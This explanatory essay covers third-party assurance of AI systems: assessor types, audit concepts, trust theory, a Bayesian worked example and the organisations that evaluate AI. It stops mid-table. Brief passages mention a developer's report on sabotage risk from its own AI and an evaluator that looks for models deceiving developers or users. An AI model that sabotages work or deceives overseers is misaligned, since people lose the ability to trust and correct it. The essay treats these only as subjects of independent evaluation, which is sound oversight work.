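# Third-party AI assurance: what justified trust requires and how independent evaluations are organised

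## What is third-party AI assurance?

In third-party AI assurance, people outside a company examine its AI systems and practices and report whether claims about them are true, so that others can rely on the findings. It covers ordinary products, such as software that sifts job applications, as well as the general-purpose models behind chatbots and coding agents. Evaluators, testers, auditors and certifiers all do this work, and "assessor" refers to any of them.

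Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by its own AI. Outsiders can follow the reasoning in a report like that but have little means of checking it, because much of the evidence is held inside the company. The company also has a commercial interest in the conclusion. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the report, giving readers a second judgement from people who could understand the evidence and had no such interest. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts the review among the first audits at AAL-1, the lowest of four proposed "AI Assurance Levels" for grading how much confidence an audit supports. At that level, assessors still rely heavily on what the company tells them.

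The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines AI assurance as "measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems". Measuring means gathering data on how a system works and documents on its design and management. Evaluating means judging what the data imply for risk, often against benchmarks in a standard or a regulator's guidance. Communicating means giving the findings to people who can use them, in a report, a dashboard or eventually a certificate. The guide states that "without standards we have advice, not assurance", and so insists on agreed criteria throughout.

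The aim of third-party AI assurance is justified trust, meaning trust based on good evidence that a system will do what its makers claim. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), then a UK government body, distinguishes trust from trustworthiness. People can be harmed by trusting an untrustworthy system, or miss the benefits of a trustworthy one by avoiding it.

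### First, second and third parties

International terminology classifies assessors by their interest in what they assess. A first party makes or supplies it. A second party has a user's interest in it; *second-party conformity assessment activity* (2013), an entry in Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online dictionary, gives purchasers and prospective customers as examples. A third party is independent of both the supplier and users' interests, according to Electropedia's *third-party conformity assessment activity* (2013).

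A software firm that checks its own hiring tool for bias does first-party assurance. A supermarket chain that tries out the tool before buying it does second-party assurance. An outside laboratory that tests the tool and has no stake in the result does third-party assurance. The supermarket chain is also a deployer, meaning an organisation that uses an AI system, whoever built it.

First-party work has advantages. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a US Commerce Department agency, found in *Independent Evaluations* (2024) that companies' internal evaluations were then more mature and robust than independent ones, and that insiders benefit from access to relevant material. It also warned that pressure to open internal reviews to outsiders could make them less thorough. But people who evaluate their own company may be more lenient than outsiders, and NTIA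 concluded that self-assessment was unlikely to be enough.

*ABC's of Conformity Assessment*, a primer from the US standards agency NIST (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), says that buyers and regulators generally accept a supplier's own declaration that a product meets requirements when a failure would do little damage, when the law punishes makers of faulty goods, or when the goods can be pulled from the market. AI does not always meet these conditions. A biased hiring tool can deny many people jobs before anyone notices the pattern. If thieves copy a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), a recall cannot recover the copies.

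Buyers' checks have limits too. CDEI argued that business interests along the whole supply chain make first-party and second-party assurance insufficient in many cases. A deployer that has already built a service around a tool, for example, has its own reasons to want a favourable assessment.

### One hiring tool, five kinds of work

The UK guide describes a growing company that has built an AI system to sift candidates in a recruitment campaign. An outside auditor agrees the scope with the company's staff, obtains data and access to the system, and measures the outcomes. The auditor finds that the model favours candidates from a certain area. Home address can correlate with ethnicity, age or disability, so the preference may amount to bias against a protected group. The same tool can illustrate the differences between five terms that people often use loosely.

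Evaluation is any activity that measures or characterises what a system or an organisation does. Suppose 300 of every 1,000 applicants from one district pass an initial screening, against 180 of every 1,000 from another. The evaluation yields those two rates and the ratio between them, 0.6, but does not determine whether the gap is lawful or acceptable. Carnahan and Phelps make the same distinction for laboratory testing, which produces information that can support a formal statement of conformity but does not include one.

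Verification checks whether one specific claim is true. The maker might claim that the tool never receives home addresses, and an assessor could confirm this by inspecting the inputs. The tool could still favour one district, because the name of a school or the length of a commute carries some of the same information. A company that chooses which claims to submit can therefore strongly influence what verification finds.

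An audit is a systematic examination, against stated criteria, that ends in a conclusion others can rely on. It usually includes both evaluation and verification. Before auditing the hiring tool, the auditor needs to know what counts as bias, how to measure it, and how much of it is tolerable. The UK guide cites published standards relevant to each question, including ISO/IEC TR 24027. The audit's conclusion applies only to what the criteria cover. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the electrical safety of the cord does not cover the heating element. Likewise, an audit of the hiring tool for ethnic bias provides no evidence about disability bias or about whether the tool picks good employees.

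In the UK example, the auditor then helps the developers fix the problem. This is useful to the company, but it would compromise the auditor's objectivity if the same firm later audited the repaired tool. *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) argues more generally that a firm's objectivity deserves scrutiny if it helped an AI developer design the controls it now reviews.

Certification is a formal third-party statement that a product, process or person meets a standard. The maker of the hiring tool could seek a certificate for the product, or one under the standard ISO/IEC 42001 for its management system, the procedures its staff follow to build and monitor AI. Buyers can easily confuse the two, but a company can follow its procedures faithfully and still sell a tool that screens applicants unfairly. Certificates also need surveillance, in which certifiers repeat some of their checks to see whether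 the statement still holds. This matters a great deal for AI because a retrained model is no longer the one the certifier examined.

Accreditation is official recognition that an assessing body is competent and impartial. In Britain, the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS) grants it. UKAS would assess the certifier's staff, methods and impartiality, while the certifier would test the hiring tool. The chain of checking ends with the accreditation bodies, which, as Carnahan and Phelps explain, make a first-party declaration that they themselves meet the standard for accreditors. Peer assessment, in which staff of similar bodies examine one another, gives that declaration some outside support.

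### Who relies on the result

Relying parties are the people and organisations that act on an assessor's report, and each has a different decision to make. CDEI's list includes executives, frontline staff, regulators and people affected by a system's decisions. Brundage and colleagues add investors and insurers.

| Relying party | What it must decide | What it needs from an assessor |
|---|---|---|
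| Business or public body buying AI | Whether to buy and deploy the system, and with what safeguards | Who did the work, what they examined, what they left out |
| Regulator | Whether the company complies with the law, and whether to step in | Findings against legal requirements, including some unfit for publication |
| Insurer | Whether to offer cover, and at what price | Standardised risk data that allow comparison between companies |
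| Investor | Whether to fund the company | Evidence that its safety and security claims hold |
| Company board | Whether to release a product, delay it or order repairs | The full findings, unwelcome ones included |
| Citizen, worker or job applicant | Whether to accept a decision or challenge it | A plain account of how the system affects them |

Some of these decisions are hard to make without outside evidence. According to Brundage and colleagues, some insurers exclude harms from AI altogether because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly understood. Buyers also face legal uncertainty because the standard of care for deploying the most advanced models is unsettled. A company that acts in good faith today could later be found negligent, and a credible audit lets it document beforehand that it took care.

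No single report serves all these readers equally well. A firm choosing software mainly wants to reduce uncertainty at a reasonable cost. A government that relies on a company's promise may need evidence strong enough to rule out deliberate deception, and gathering that evidence takes far more time, money and access.

### Why publishing more does not replace an assessor

Brundage and colleagues think AI companies could and should disclose more to outsiders than they do, but doubt that disclosure alone can support well-founded trust, partly because some details are rightly secret. Developers already withhold parts of their analysis of how someone might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons, because publishing them could help someone do so. A full description of a model's safeguards would help people who want to break them. Companies also have commercial reasons for secrecy, such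 as protecting trade secrets and customers' data.

The other difficulty is interpreting what companies do publish. Most executives, and nearly all citizens, cannot judge whether a safety test resembled real use, whether its result carries over to other conditions, or whether the company softened a bad finding, so they can learn little from a safety score.

Testing the public product does not fill the gap, because members of the public have only black-box access, which means they see only what goes into a system and what comes out. Grey-box access adds some internals, such as a model's intermediate reasoning, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. Some systems may never be released to the public, because their developers use them only in-house.

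Financial auditors read confidential records under strict terms and publish a conclusion that shareholders can use. AI assessors do not always get such access. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) reports that assurance firms see lack of information as a barrier. It explains that clients may withhold material to protect commercial secrets or because they fear that sharing too much will weaken their security. For the assessor's own report, NTIA considers it critical to disclose the audit's scope and method, because readers otherwise cannot understand the result or compare it with another.

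### From accountancy to AI

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, and so does the basic structure. CDEI took over the profession's five elements of an assurance engagement:

- a relationship between three parties, namely the party responsible for the subject, the practitioner who examines it and the user of the result;
- a subject that lends itself to consistent measurement;
- suitable criteria;
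- enough evidence of the right kind;
- a conclusion.

Brundage and colleagues cite the collapses of Enron and Wirecard as warnings from accountancy of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. AI assurance has largely adopted accountancy's auditee-pays model, in which the company being assessed chooses and pays its assessor.

Product testing shows that a market can sustain independent checks. Manufacturers pay organisations such as Underwriters Laboratories to certify their goods when buyers avoid uncertified ones. In other fields, governments made checks mandatory after people died. The United States required medicines to be approved before sale only after a 1937 disaster with the drug sulfanilamide killed more than 100 people. Aviation is a partial exception, since industry leaders themselves championed the Air Commerce Act of 1926. They believed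 the aeroplane could not reach its full commercial potential unless the federal government improved and maintained safety standards.

AI assurance borrows from safety engineering the practice of examining a whole system, including its people and procedures, because parts that work well separately can fail together. Brundage and colleagues take the Boeing 737 MAX disasters as evidence that it is dangerous to let a manufacturer certify too much of its own work.

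CDEI's December 2021 roadmap applied this tradition to AI. It described two problems: organisations must find out reliably whether a system deserves trust, and convey the evidence in a form others can use. CDEI also foresaw "ethics washing", in which companies commission assurance selectively to improve their reputations.

The main American statement on the subject is NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), published in March 2024 after more than 1,400 public comments. It describes accountability as a chain in which information about a system makes independent evaluation possible, and evaluation contributes to consequences such as liability, regulation or lost business. On this view, even an excellent audit achieves little if nobody acts on it. One of the report's eight non-binding recommendations was that federal agencies require independent evaluation of high-risk AI in some circumstances,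 both before and after release. Alan Davidson, who then led the agency, compared such audits to the financial audits of public companies, according to Roll Call's *US agency calls for audits of AI systems to ensure accountability* (2024).

By 2025 Britain had a growing AI assurance market, but its government still said the quality of the services was unclear. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues wrote that auditing of frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, did not yet exist in the full sense they meant. Most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and most assessments covered only one point in time.

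Political interest then rose quickly. Rubio-Licht (2026) reported in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that in September 2026 leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing an industry body to test advanced models before deployment. On 29 September the White House released an accord under which AI developers would bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Desai, who runs Schellman, a firm that sells accredited AI assurance, objected that the accord defined neither who qualifies nor what independence requires. Stricter rules on qualifications could bring Schellman business, but she is right that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different rigour.

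According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, three US states have meanwhile laid the legal groundwork for audits of frontier models. In early December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to deadlines under the accord. They pledged to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls in place a month later. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish.

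## When does an assessor's report justify trust?

Once auditors begin to report under the White House accord, buyers, regulators and the public will have to decide how much to believe them. A favourable report justifies trust to the extent that a bad system would probably not have received one. That depends on the assessor's skill and honesty. Readers also need to understand what the assessor checked.

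### Trust and trustworthiness

The British philosopher Onora O'Neill argued in *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009) that audit is worth having because it can reveal who is trustworthy and who is not, which gives people reasons to grant or refuse their trust. She disputed the common view that auditors exist to increase trust. Nobody can produce trust directly, because other people decide whether to give it, and it benefits them only when they place it well. Investors who handed their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff trusted too much, while parents who refused the MMR vaccine for their children trusted too little. An audit therefore does harm if it encourages people to trust the untrustworthy.

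In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill called having more trust "a stupid aim" and said she would prefer more trust in the trustworthy and none in the rest. She also said that people asked "do you trust teachers?" should reply "to do what?" She might trust a particular teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. Once the task is settled, people can ask whether the teacher is competent, honest and reliable.

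People usually learn whom to trust through repeated dealings, but they cannot do this with large institutions whose work they do not understand. Direct evidence is also scarce, because untrustworthy people have to hide what they are. People therefore need indirect evidence, and audit is one source of it. Opinion polls help little because they measure general attitudes. In a 2007 Ipsos MORI poll, 90% of British respondents said they generally trusted doctors to tell the truth, and 18% said the same of journalists, but a person cannot tell from these figures whether to believe a particular doctor or journalist.

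O'Neill doubts that most systems of accountability supply such evidence well. In her 2009 lecture, she argued that reported public trust had fallen during the decades in which accountability grew stricter. Her argument for well-placed trust does not depend on this claim, which is the weakest part of her case. It relies on the polls she distrusts, and in her talk on rebuilding trust she found little evidence in them that trust had declined.

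### Warranted trust in AI

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues, 2021) defines trust in AI more exactly. Under its definition, a person trusts a model if they believe it will keep to a particular "contract" and accept being vulnerable if it does not. The contract can be any behaviour people expect of the model, such as not discriminating by race, but it must be explicit. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it is capable of keeping it.

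Trust is warranted when the model's trustworthiness causes it. This means the user's trust would fall if the model became worse at keeping the contract and nothing else changed. Jacovi and colleagues give the example of a user who trusts a model because it has a polished interface. Developers with large budgets tend to build both good interfaces and accurate models, but this user would still trust the model if someone secretly degraded its predictions, so the trust is unwarranted. They also cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly improving their accuracy.

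Unwarranted trust can turn out well if the model happens to be good. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) separates appropriate trust from warranted trust, since a user can arrive at the right level of trust for the wrong reasons. *Are we measuring trust correctly in explainability, interpretability, and transparency research?* (2022) sets the goal of avoiding both unwarranted trust and unwarranted distrust, but notes that this simple scheme misses much of how trust works in practice.

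Some users can judge a model by following its reasoning, but most relying parties have to judge it from test results, records of real use or an expert's opinion. Jacovi and colleagues describe trust based on such evidence as trust in the evaluation. Ideally, only systems that can fulfil the contract would pass an evaluation. Real evaluations fall short of this, and readers need to know by how much.

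### What a report needs

For a system's quality to influence what a reader believes, it has to show up in the evidence, then in the assessor's conclusion, then in the published report, and then in the reader's understanding. This requires a precise claim, suitable criteria, enough evidence, a competent assessor, freedom to report bad news, a report the reader understands, and findings that still apply. Meeting one condition well cannot make up for failing another. Most of these conditions have counterparts in the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2022), the Malaysian edition of an international standard for assurance on matters other than past financial statements.

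The claim "Our hiring tool is fair" is too vague to check. An assessor could find a more specific claim false, such as "From January to June, the tool passed applicants from each ethnic group at no less than 80% of the highest group's rate." Jacovi and colleagues note that there are several formal measures of fairness and that no system can satisfy all of them. If an assessor confirms only that a tool is "fair", readers have to guess which measure it met. In the British Academy's *Accuracy, Independence, and Trust*, O'Neill observes that people are generally better at deciding whether to trust a specific claim than whether to trust an institution in all matters.

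The criteria have to suit the claim. Under ISAE 3000 they must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Its example is customer satisfaction, which one company might measure by the complaints it resolved and another by repeat purchases. A company could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so if it picks the more favourable one, an assessor can do flawless work without establishing anything the reader cares about. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own criteria for this reason.

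Accountants judge evidence by quantity and quality, and ISAE 3000 requires them to consider evidence that contradicts the client's account as well as evidence that supports it. For AI, the test cases must also resemble the cases the system will handle. Suppose an assessor tests the hiring tool on 5,000 applications for office jobs in London, and a hospital in Glasgow then uses it to recruit nurses. The large sample does not help the hospital much, because the tool may treat nurses' applications quite differently.

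A competent assessor understands both assurance and the subject being assessed. ISAE 3000 requires the person in charge of an engagement to have extensive training in assurance and enough understanding of the subject to take responsibility for the conclusion. An accountant new to machine learning might not notice that the test applications were also in the tool's training data, which would make its results look better than they are, while a machine-learning researcher new to auditing might let the company choose the sample.

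An assessor must also be free to report bad results. Accountants can qualify a conclusion with an "except for", issue an adverse one, or decline to give one. They must normally refuse a job if the client restricts the work so tightly that they expect to reach no conclusion. An AI assessor lacks this freedom if its contract lets the client block publication. Readers then see only favourable reports, and when no report appears, they cannot tell whether the result was bad or no assessment took place. Conflicts of interest can have the same effect even where the contract allows publication.

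Even an honest report is of little use to a reader who misunderstands it. O'Neill compares some systems of accountability to medical consent forms, which are often so complex that a patient's signature protects the doctor without informing the patient. Simplifying can also mislead readers. Counting exam passes to rank schools in league tables makes sense only if marks in every subject mean the same thing, which many people doubt. A single safety score for an AI system can similarly hide bad results on rare and dangerous requests behind good results on common ones.

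Findings can also go out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and the software around them. They want audit findings to state their assumptions and to lapse automatically when those assumptions fail. Under ISAE 3000, practitioners have no duty to run more checks after the date of the report, although they must respond if they learn of facts that would have changed it. This works tolerably well for a report on last year's performance, which is already fixed, but badly for a report on a hiring tool that the maker updates every month.

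### How far a pass should change a reader's mind

Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the assessor's skill and honesty matter. The numbers here are invented. Suppose a buyer thinks there is an 80% chance that a system meets its maker's claim. The assessor passes 95% of systems that do meet their claims and catches 70% of those that do not, so 30% of failing systems also pass. The buyer's confidence after a pass should be:

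P(meets claim | pass) = P(pass | meets) × P(meets) ÷ [P(pass | meets) × P(meets) + P(pass | fails) × P(fails)]

= (0.95 × 0.80) ÷ (0.95 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20) = 0.76 ÷ 0.82 ≈ 93%

In a batch of 1,000 such systems, 800 would meet their claims, and 760 of those would pass. Of the 200 that would not meet their claims, 60 would also pass. So 60 of the 820 passes, or about 7%, would be wrong.

The likelihood ratio, P(pass | meets) ÷ P(pass | fails), measures how strong a pass is as evidence. The buyer multiplies the odds before the report by this ratio to get the odds after it. Here the starting odds are 4 to 1 and the ratio is 0.95 ÷ 0.30, or about 3.2, so the odds after a pass are about 12.7 to 1. Other assessors would provide much weaker evidence.

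| Assessor | Failing systems that pass | Likelihood ratio of a pass | Confidence after a pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 70% of failing systems and reports honestly | 30% | 3.2 | 93% |
| Catches 70%, but half of those adverse findings become passes | 65% | 1.5 | 85% |
| Catches 20% and reports honestly | 80% | 1.2 | 83% |

In the middle row's scenario, someone turns half of the correct findings against failing systems into passes but leaves the mistaken findings against sound systems unchanged. If they also turned half of the mistaken findings into passes, the result would be 86%.

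A pass from a skilled assessor who hides half of the failures therefore gives the buyer barely more reason for trust than a pass from an honest assessor who misses four failures in five. The two reports would look the same, since both contain a pass. If an assessor passes everything, a pass has a likelihood ratio of 1 and the buyer's confidence stays at 80%.

An adverse finding from the honest assessor who catches 70% of failures would also change the buyer's confidence, cutting it from 80% to about 22%. If the finding came from the honest assessor who catches only 20%, confidence would fall to 50%, because that assessor wrongly fails as many sound systems as it correctly fails bad ones.

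Whether a report justifies trust also depends on how confident the reader already is and how confident they need to be. A sceptic who starts out 50% confident in a system would reach only 76% after the best assessor in the table passes it. A buyer who starts at 80% but needs 99%, perhaps because a failure could kill someone, needs an assessor who catches about 96% of failing systems.

Readers seldom know an assessor's real catch rate, and according to ISAE 3000, accountants cannot ordinarily quantify the level of assurance they plan to obtain. The formula also takes the claim as given. If the claim is vague or the developer has changed the system since the test, readers can do the arithmetic correctly and still answer the wrong question.

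### Limited and reasonable assurance

Accountants express the strength of their conclusions in words rather than numbers, mainly by distinguishing reasonable assurance from limited assurance. Both concern "engagement risk", the risk of giving the wrong conclusion about information that is materially misstated, meaning wrong by enough to matter. This can happen when an error arises, the company's own controls miss it, and the practitioner misses it too. Practitioners directly influence only their own chance of missing it, which they call detection risk. Detection risk corresponds to the share of failing systems that the honest assessors in the table miss.

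For reasonable assurance, practitioners reduce engagement risk to an acceptably low level and state a positive opinion. The auditor of the hiring tool might write: "In our opinion, the company's statement about selection rates is correct in all material respects." For limited assurance, practitioners do less work, accept a higher risk and state their conclusion in negative form: "Nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe the statement is materially misstated." They might rely mainly on questioning staff and making broad comparisons, examine fewer items, use quarterly instead of monthly figures, and leave the company's controls untested. But if something looks wrong, they have to keep investigating until they can tell whether it is.

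In a limited assurance report, the practitioner states only that no problem came to their attention. This wording is accurate but easy to read too much into, because someone who barely looked could truthfully say the same. ISAE 3000 therefore requires practitioners to summarise the work they did and to warn readers that limited assurance is substantially lower than reasonable assurance. Readers need the summary because limited assurance can range from just enough to give them some meaningful confidence to just short of reasonable assurance. When a wrong conclusion would seriously harm users, only reasonable assurance may be meaningful to them.

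Reasonable assurance also falls short of certainty, because auditors test samples, rely on judgement and work with evidence that is often persuasive but not conclusive.

*ISSA 5000 Bulletin 1* (2025), from the Kenyan accountants' institute ICPAK, shows the profession applying the same two terms to sustainability reports. The AI Assurance Levels that Brundage and colleagues propose would serve a similar purpose in audits of frontier AI developers.

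### What the public thinks an audit guarantees

Accountants have long worried that the public expects more from an audit than it delivers. They call this the expectation gap, a term that ACCA's *Closing the expectation gap in audit* (2019) traces to a 1974 paper by Carl Liggio, a lawyer at an accountancy firm. ACCA, a global body for accountants, surveyed 1,000 members of the public in each of 11 countries. Only 34% picked the correct description of an auditor's role, which is to give an opinion on whether a company's accounts present a true and fair view and are free of material mistakes. The figure was 48% in Greece and 25% in the UK. Across all countries, 55% agreed that companies would not fail if auditors did their job properly, although a company with accurate accounts can still go bankrupt because customers no longer want its products.

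These results probably overstate the confusion somewhat. One of the wrong answers was that an auditor "verifies" that the accounts contain no material mistakes, and someone who roughly understands what auditors do could choose it. The question about company failure is also ambiguous, since a person might agree with it because they think auditors' job should be wider. Still, most respondents did not recognise the difference between an opinion and a guarantee, which matters a great deal to anyone who relies on an audit.

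ACCA divides the audit expectation gap into three parts: a knowledge gap, where people misunderstand what auditors do; a performance gap, where auditors fall short of their own standards; and an "evolution gap", where the public wants auditors to do more than the standards require. ACCA admits that some accountants have used public ignorance as an excuse to resist change, and it rejects that excuse. AI assessors could be tempted to use the same excuse. If buyers wrongly believe that an audited hiring tool is fair to everyone, explaining the audit's narrow scope would correct that belief, but the buyers may also be right to want a wider audit.

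### When a certificate is enough

A British study suggests that many people would accept a certificate for AI without asking what it was based on. The UK government's Responsible Technology Adoption Unit commissioned the study, Thinks Insight & Strategy's *Public Attitudes Towards AI Assurance* (2024). The researchers recruited 35 people from across the UK, with a mix of backgrounds and attitudes to technology. Each joined two 90-minute online focus groups, a week apart. The first covered AI, trust and initial views of assurance. In the second, participants discussed assurance terms in relation to driverless cars, personalised healthcare, lesson planning and facial recognition for unlocking phones.

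None of the participants had heard of "AI assurance". They usually decided whether to trust a product without much thought, going by its brand, friends' recommendations, how well made it looked, or a familiar symbol. For most of them, knowing that an AI product had a certificate was enough to build trust. They were more interested in who issued the certificate than in how the process worked, and they wanted an issuer with technical expertise and no stake in selling AI. They did not think developers could credibly assess their own products.

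Many of the participants who were less confident with technology would not trust a driverless car even if it had a certificate, and some people wanted to see others using such cars first. Waiting is sensible if someone examines the accident records that build up in the meantime. Trusting the cars only because other people are willing to take the risk is the kind of copying that O'Neill warns against.

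Discussion groups with 35 people cannot show how common these attitudes are among the public, and the participants were reacting to imagined certificates, with no money or safety at stake. Still, their comments suggest that people may misunderstand what a certificate or symbol covers, or not think to ask. One participant said she would not use a website without a padlock because it would not be secure, but the padlock only shows that the connection is encrypted, and a fraudulent shop can have one too. Most participants also struggled to see how technology could treat job applicants unfairly, so they would have had little reason to ask whether a certificate for a hiring tool covered bias.

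Trust based only on a certification badge is unjustified because it doesn't depend on what makes the badge reliable. If the issuer stopped testing products but kept selling the badge, people who looked only for the badge would trust it as much as before, just as the user in Jacovi and colleagues' example keeps trusting a degraded model with a polished interface. Even if the badge is reliable, these people are right about it only by luck.

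People can have good reason to trust an AI system without reading technical reports if they have grounds to believe that the issuer of its certificate is competent and independent and refuses products that fail. The participants named the right qualities in an issuer, but they would still need evidence that a particular issuer has them. Thinks Insight & Strategy concluded that the public generally neither wants nor needs detailed information to trust an AI system. That may be true of winning people's trust, but it does not show whether the system deserves it.

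### Do assessors only move the problem?

Someone has to trust the assessors too, so they may seem only to move the problem from the AI company to the auditor. O'Neill (2002), in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, excerpts from her Reith Lectures, noted that auditors scrutinise accounts and then asked whether the auditors are trustworthy. She saw no complete answer to the old question of who guards the guardians. Every safeguard is incomplete and depends in the end on trust. Adding safeguards does not remove the difficulty. In the BBC text of the lecture, she remarked that "a regress of guarantees is no better for being longer" unless it leads to a source people trust.

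O'Neill is right that assessors cannot offer certainty, but they can provide evidence even to someone who only partly trusts them. For example, the buyer who starts at 80% might think there is a 90% chance that the assessor is the honest one who catches 70% of failures, and a 10% chance that the assessor passes everything. A pass should then raise the buyer's confidence to about 91%, compared with 93% if the buyer were certain the assessor was honest. If the buyer thinks the two possibilities are equally likely, a pass should raise it to about 86%.

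A second assessor can help by catching failures the first one misses. If two honest assessors each catch 70% of failing systems and their mistakes are unrelated, a second pass raises the buyer's confidence from 93% to about 98%. If the second assessor only repeats the first one's tests on the same data, it will miss the same failures and the buyer's confidence will stay at 93%.

An assessor can also be easier to judge than an AI system. A buyer who could never examine a model's training can find out who paid the assessor, whether the assessor has ever published an adverse report, and whether systems it passed later failed. One assessor may examine many systems, so people can reuse what they learn about its record. Partnership on AI's *Building Justified Trust in AI Assurers* recommends public registers of assessors and the publication of disciplinary outcomes, both of which would make such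 checks easier.

Assessors can provide further evidence that they are trustworthy by making themselves vulnerable if they are wrong. O'Neill trusts the shop where she buys her socks because it takes them back without asking questions, which makes the shop vulnerable to her. An assessor takes a similar risk when it publishes its methods in enough detail for rivals to find mistakes, or accepts liability for negligent work.

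The objection does hold for reports from assessors the reader knows nothing about. Such a reader cannot tell whether a pass came from an expert evaluation or was given without real scrutiny, so the report should change their beliefs only a little.

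## Who carries out independent evaluations, and who checks the assessors?

Anyone deciding how far to trust an assessor needs to know what kind of institution it is, who pays for it, and who checks its work. Government institutes, non-profits, commercial firms and certification bodies carry out most independent evaluations of AI. The table shows the usual pattern, though individual organisations depart from it.

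| Assessor | Main work | Source of money | Usual access | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government institute | Tests advanced models for security risks | Taxes | Models before and after release, by agreement with developers | Research, testing tools, some results |
| Non-profit evaluator | Tests frontier models and reviews developers' safety claims | Donations, grants, some contracts | Whatever the developer grants, often black-box | Methods and many of its findings |
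| Commercial tester or consultancy | Tests a client's product or advises on its procedures | Clients' fees | Whatever the contract allows | Often only what the client chooses to release |
| Certification body | Audits a client against a published standard | Clients' fees | Documents, records and staff | The certificate and its scope, seldom the evidence |

### Government institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). The government founded it in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025. Its staff test advanced models, often before release, for dangers such as helping people carry out cyberattacks. They also publish Inspect, free software for running such tests. Developers give the institute access to their models voluntarily. According to the UK government, the institute has worked with Anthropic and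 the non-profit OpenMined on a pilot of secure enclaves. These sealed computing environments let an assessor test a model without either side revealing its secrets to the other.

The institute concentrates on the security risks of advanced AI and on developers' own evaluations. It does not try to cover the whole supply chain, so an employer worried about a hiring tool has to get assurance from another source.

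Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST. CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute, which signed testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, and took its present name in June 2025. It has also published evaluations of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CAISI did not need DeepSeek's permission, because anyone can download the models.

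Other public bodies also test AI. British police forces wanted independent tests of the accuracy and bias of live facial recognition, so they turned to the National Physical Laboratory (NPL), the country's national measurement institute. NPL subcontracted a private company, as Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) report in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*. The organisation named on a test result may therefore not have done all the work.

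### Non-profit evaluators

METR, which reviewed Anthropic's sabotage report, also measures how well models complete long tasks on their own. It is funded mainly by donations and has generally not charged developers for evaluations, although they have given it free access to models and computing credits. Apollo Research, founded in London in 2023 with philanthropic grants, looks for signs that a model deceives its developers or users. Developers have reported its findings in the documents they publish with new models. Transluce, an American non-profit founded in 2024, builds open-source tools for studying how models behave. Other researchers can use these tools to check Transluce's work.

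The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) works on standards for auditing frontier developers and on policies that would encourage companies to accept audits. It does not conduct or sell audits. Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, launched it in January 2026 after seven years at OpenAI. "We're a think tank," he told Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*. He expects existing accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to do the audits. Because few people know both AI and auditing well, he suggests teams that mix accountants, cybersecurity testers, AI safety researchers and academics.

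At its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a goal of $13 million, which would pay for 14 staff and two years of operations. Kahn lists these funders:

- the organisations Halcyon Futures, Fathom, Coefficient Giving and the Good Forever Foundation;
- Sympatico Ventures and the AI Underwriting Company;
- two individuals, Craig Falls and Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator.

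Current and former employees of frontier developers, none of them executives, have also donated to AVERI. The AI Underwriting Company insures AI risks and writes standards that auditors could check compliance with, so it stands to benefit if auditing spreads. People who adopt AVERI's standards should know about this interest, though it does not make AVERI's proposals wrong.

### Commercial firms and certifiers

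Commercial assessors range from start-ups to large professional services firms. A study by the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, a group of British regulators, found that larger providers tended to offer full audits with tailored recommendations and smaller ones lighter audits of governance.

Some of the specialists described their work to Fathom, which funds AVERI, for its newsletter article *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* Rumman Chowdhury runs Humane Intelligence, whose clients include a carmaker worried that an AI assistant might distract drivers. No ready-made test covered this risk, so her firm had to design one. She said she helps clients define what "good" means in every engagement, because clear standards do not exist. This can produce a test that fits the product well, but buyers cannot easily compare its result with another firm's.

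Tailored tests are also expensive. Partnership on AI and Resaro's *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance* warns of a two-tier market in which only large organisations can afford rigorous evaluation. The warning is plausible, but Resaro, which led the work on the paper, is a commercial testing company with a financial interest in the remedy it presents, its own quality framework.

The British Standards Institution (BSI) combines several of these roles. It is Britain's national standards body, sells certification, and tests clients' algorithms, models and datasets. Its bias tests use ISO/IEC 24027, an international document on measuring bias in AI systems. A client can therefore buy either a test of a system or a certificate for its management procedures from the same organisation.

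### How many British firms are third parties?

The British government's usual figures for this market are 524 companies and £1.01 billion in 2024. The money is gross value added, the value that firms add to the goods and services they buy in, so it is not the same as their sales. Both figures come from an economic analysis by the consultancy Frontier Economics, summarised in DSIT's *Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024). The 524 companies fall into four groups:

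| Group | Firms | Share of the 524 |
|---|---|---|
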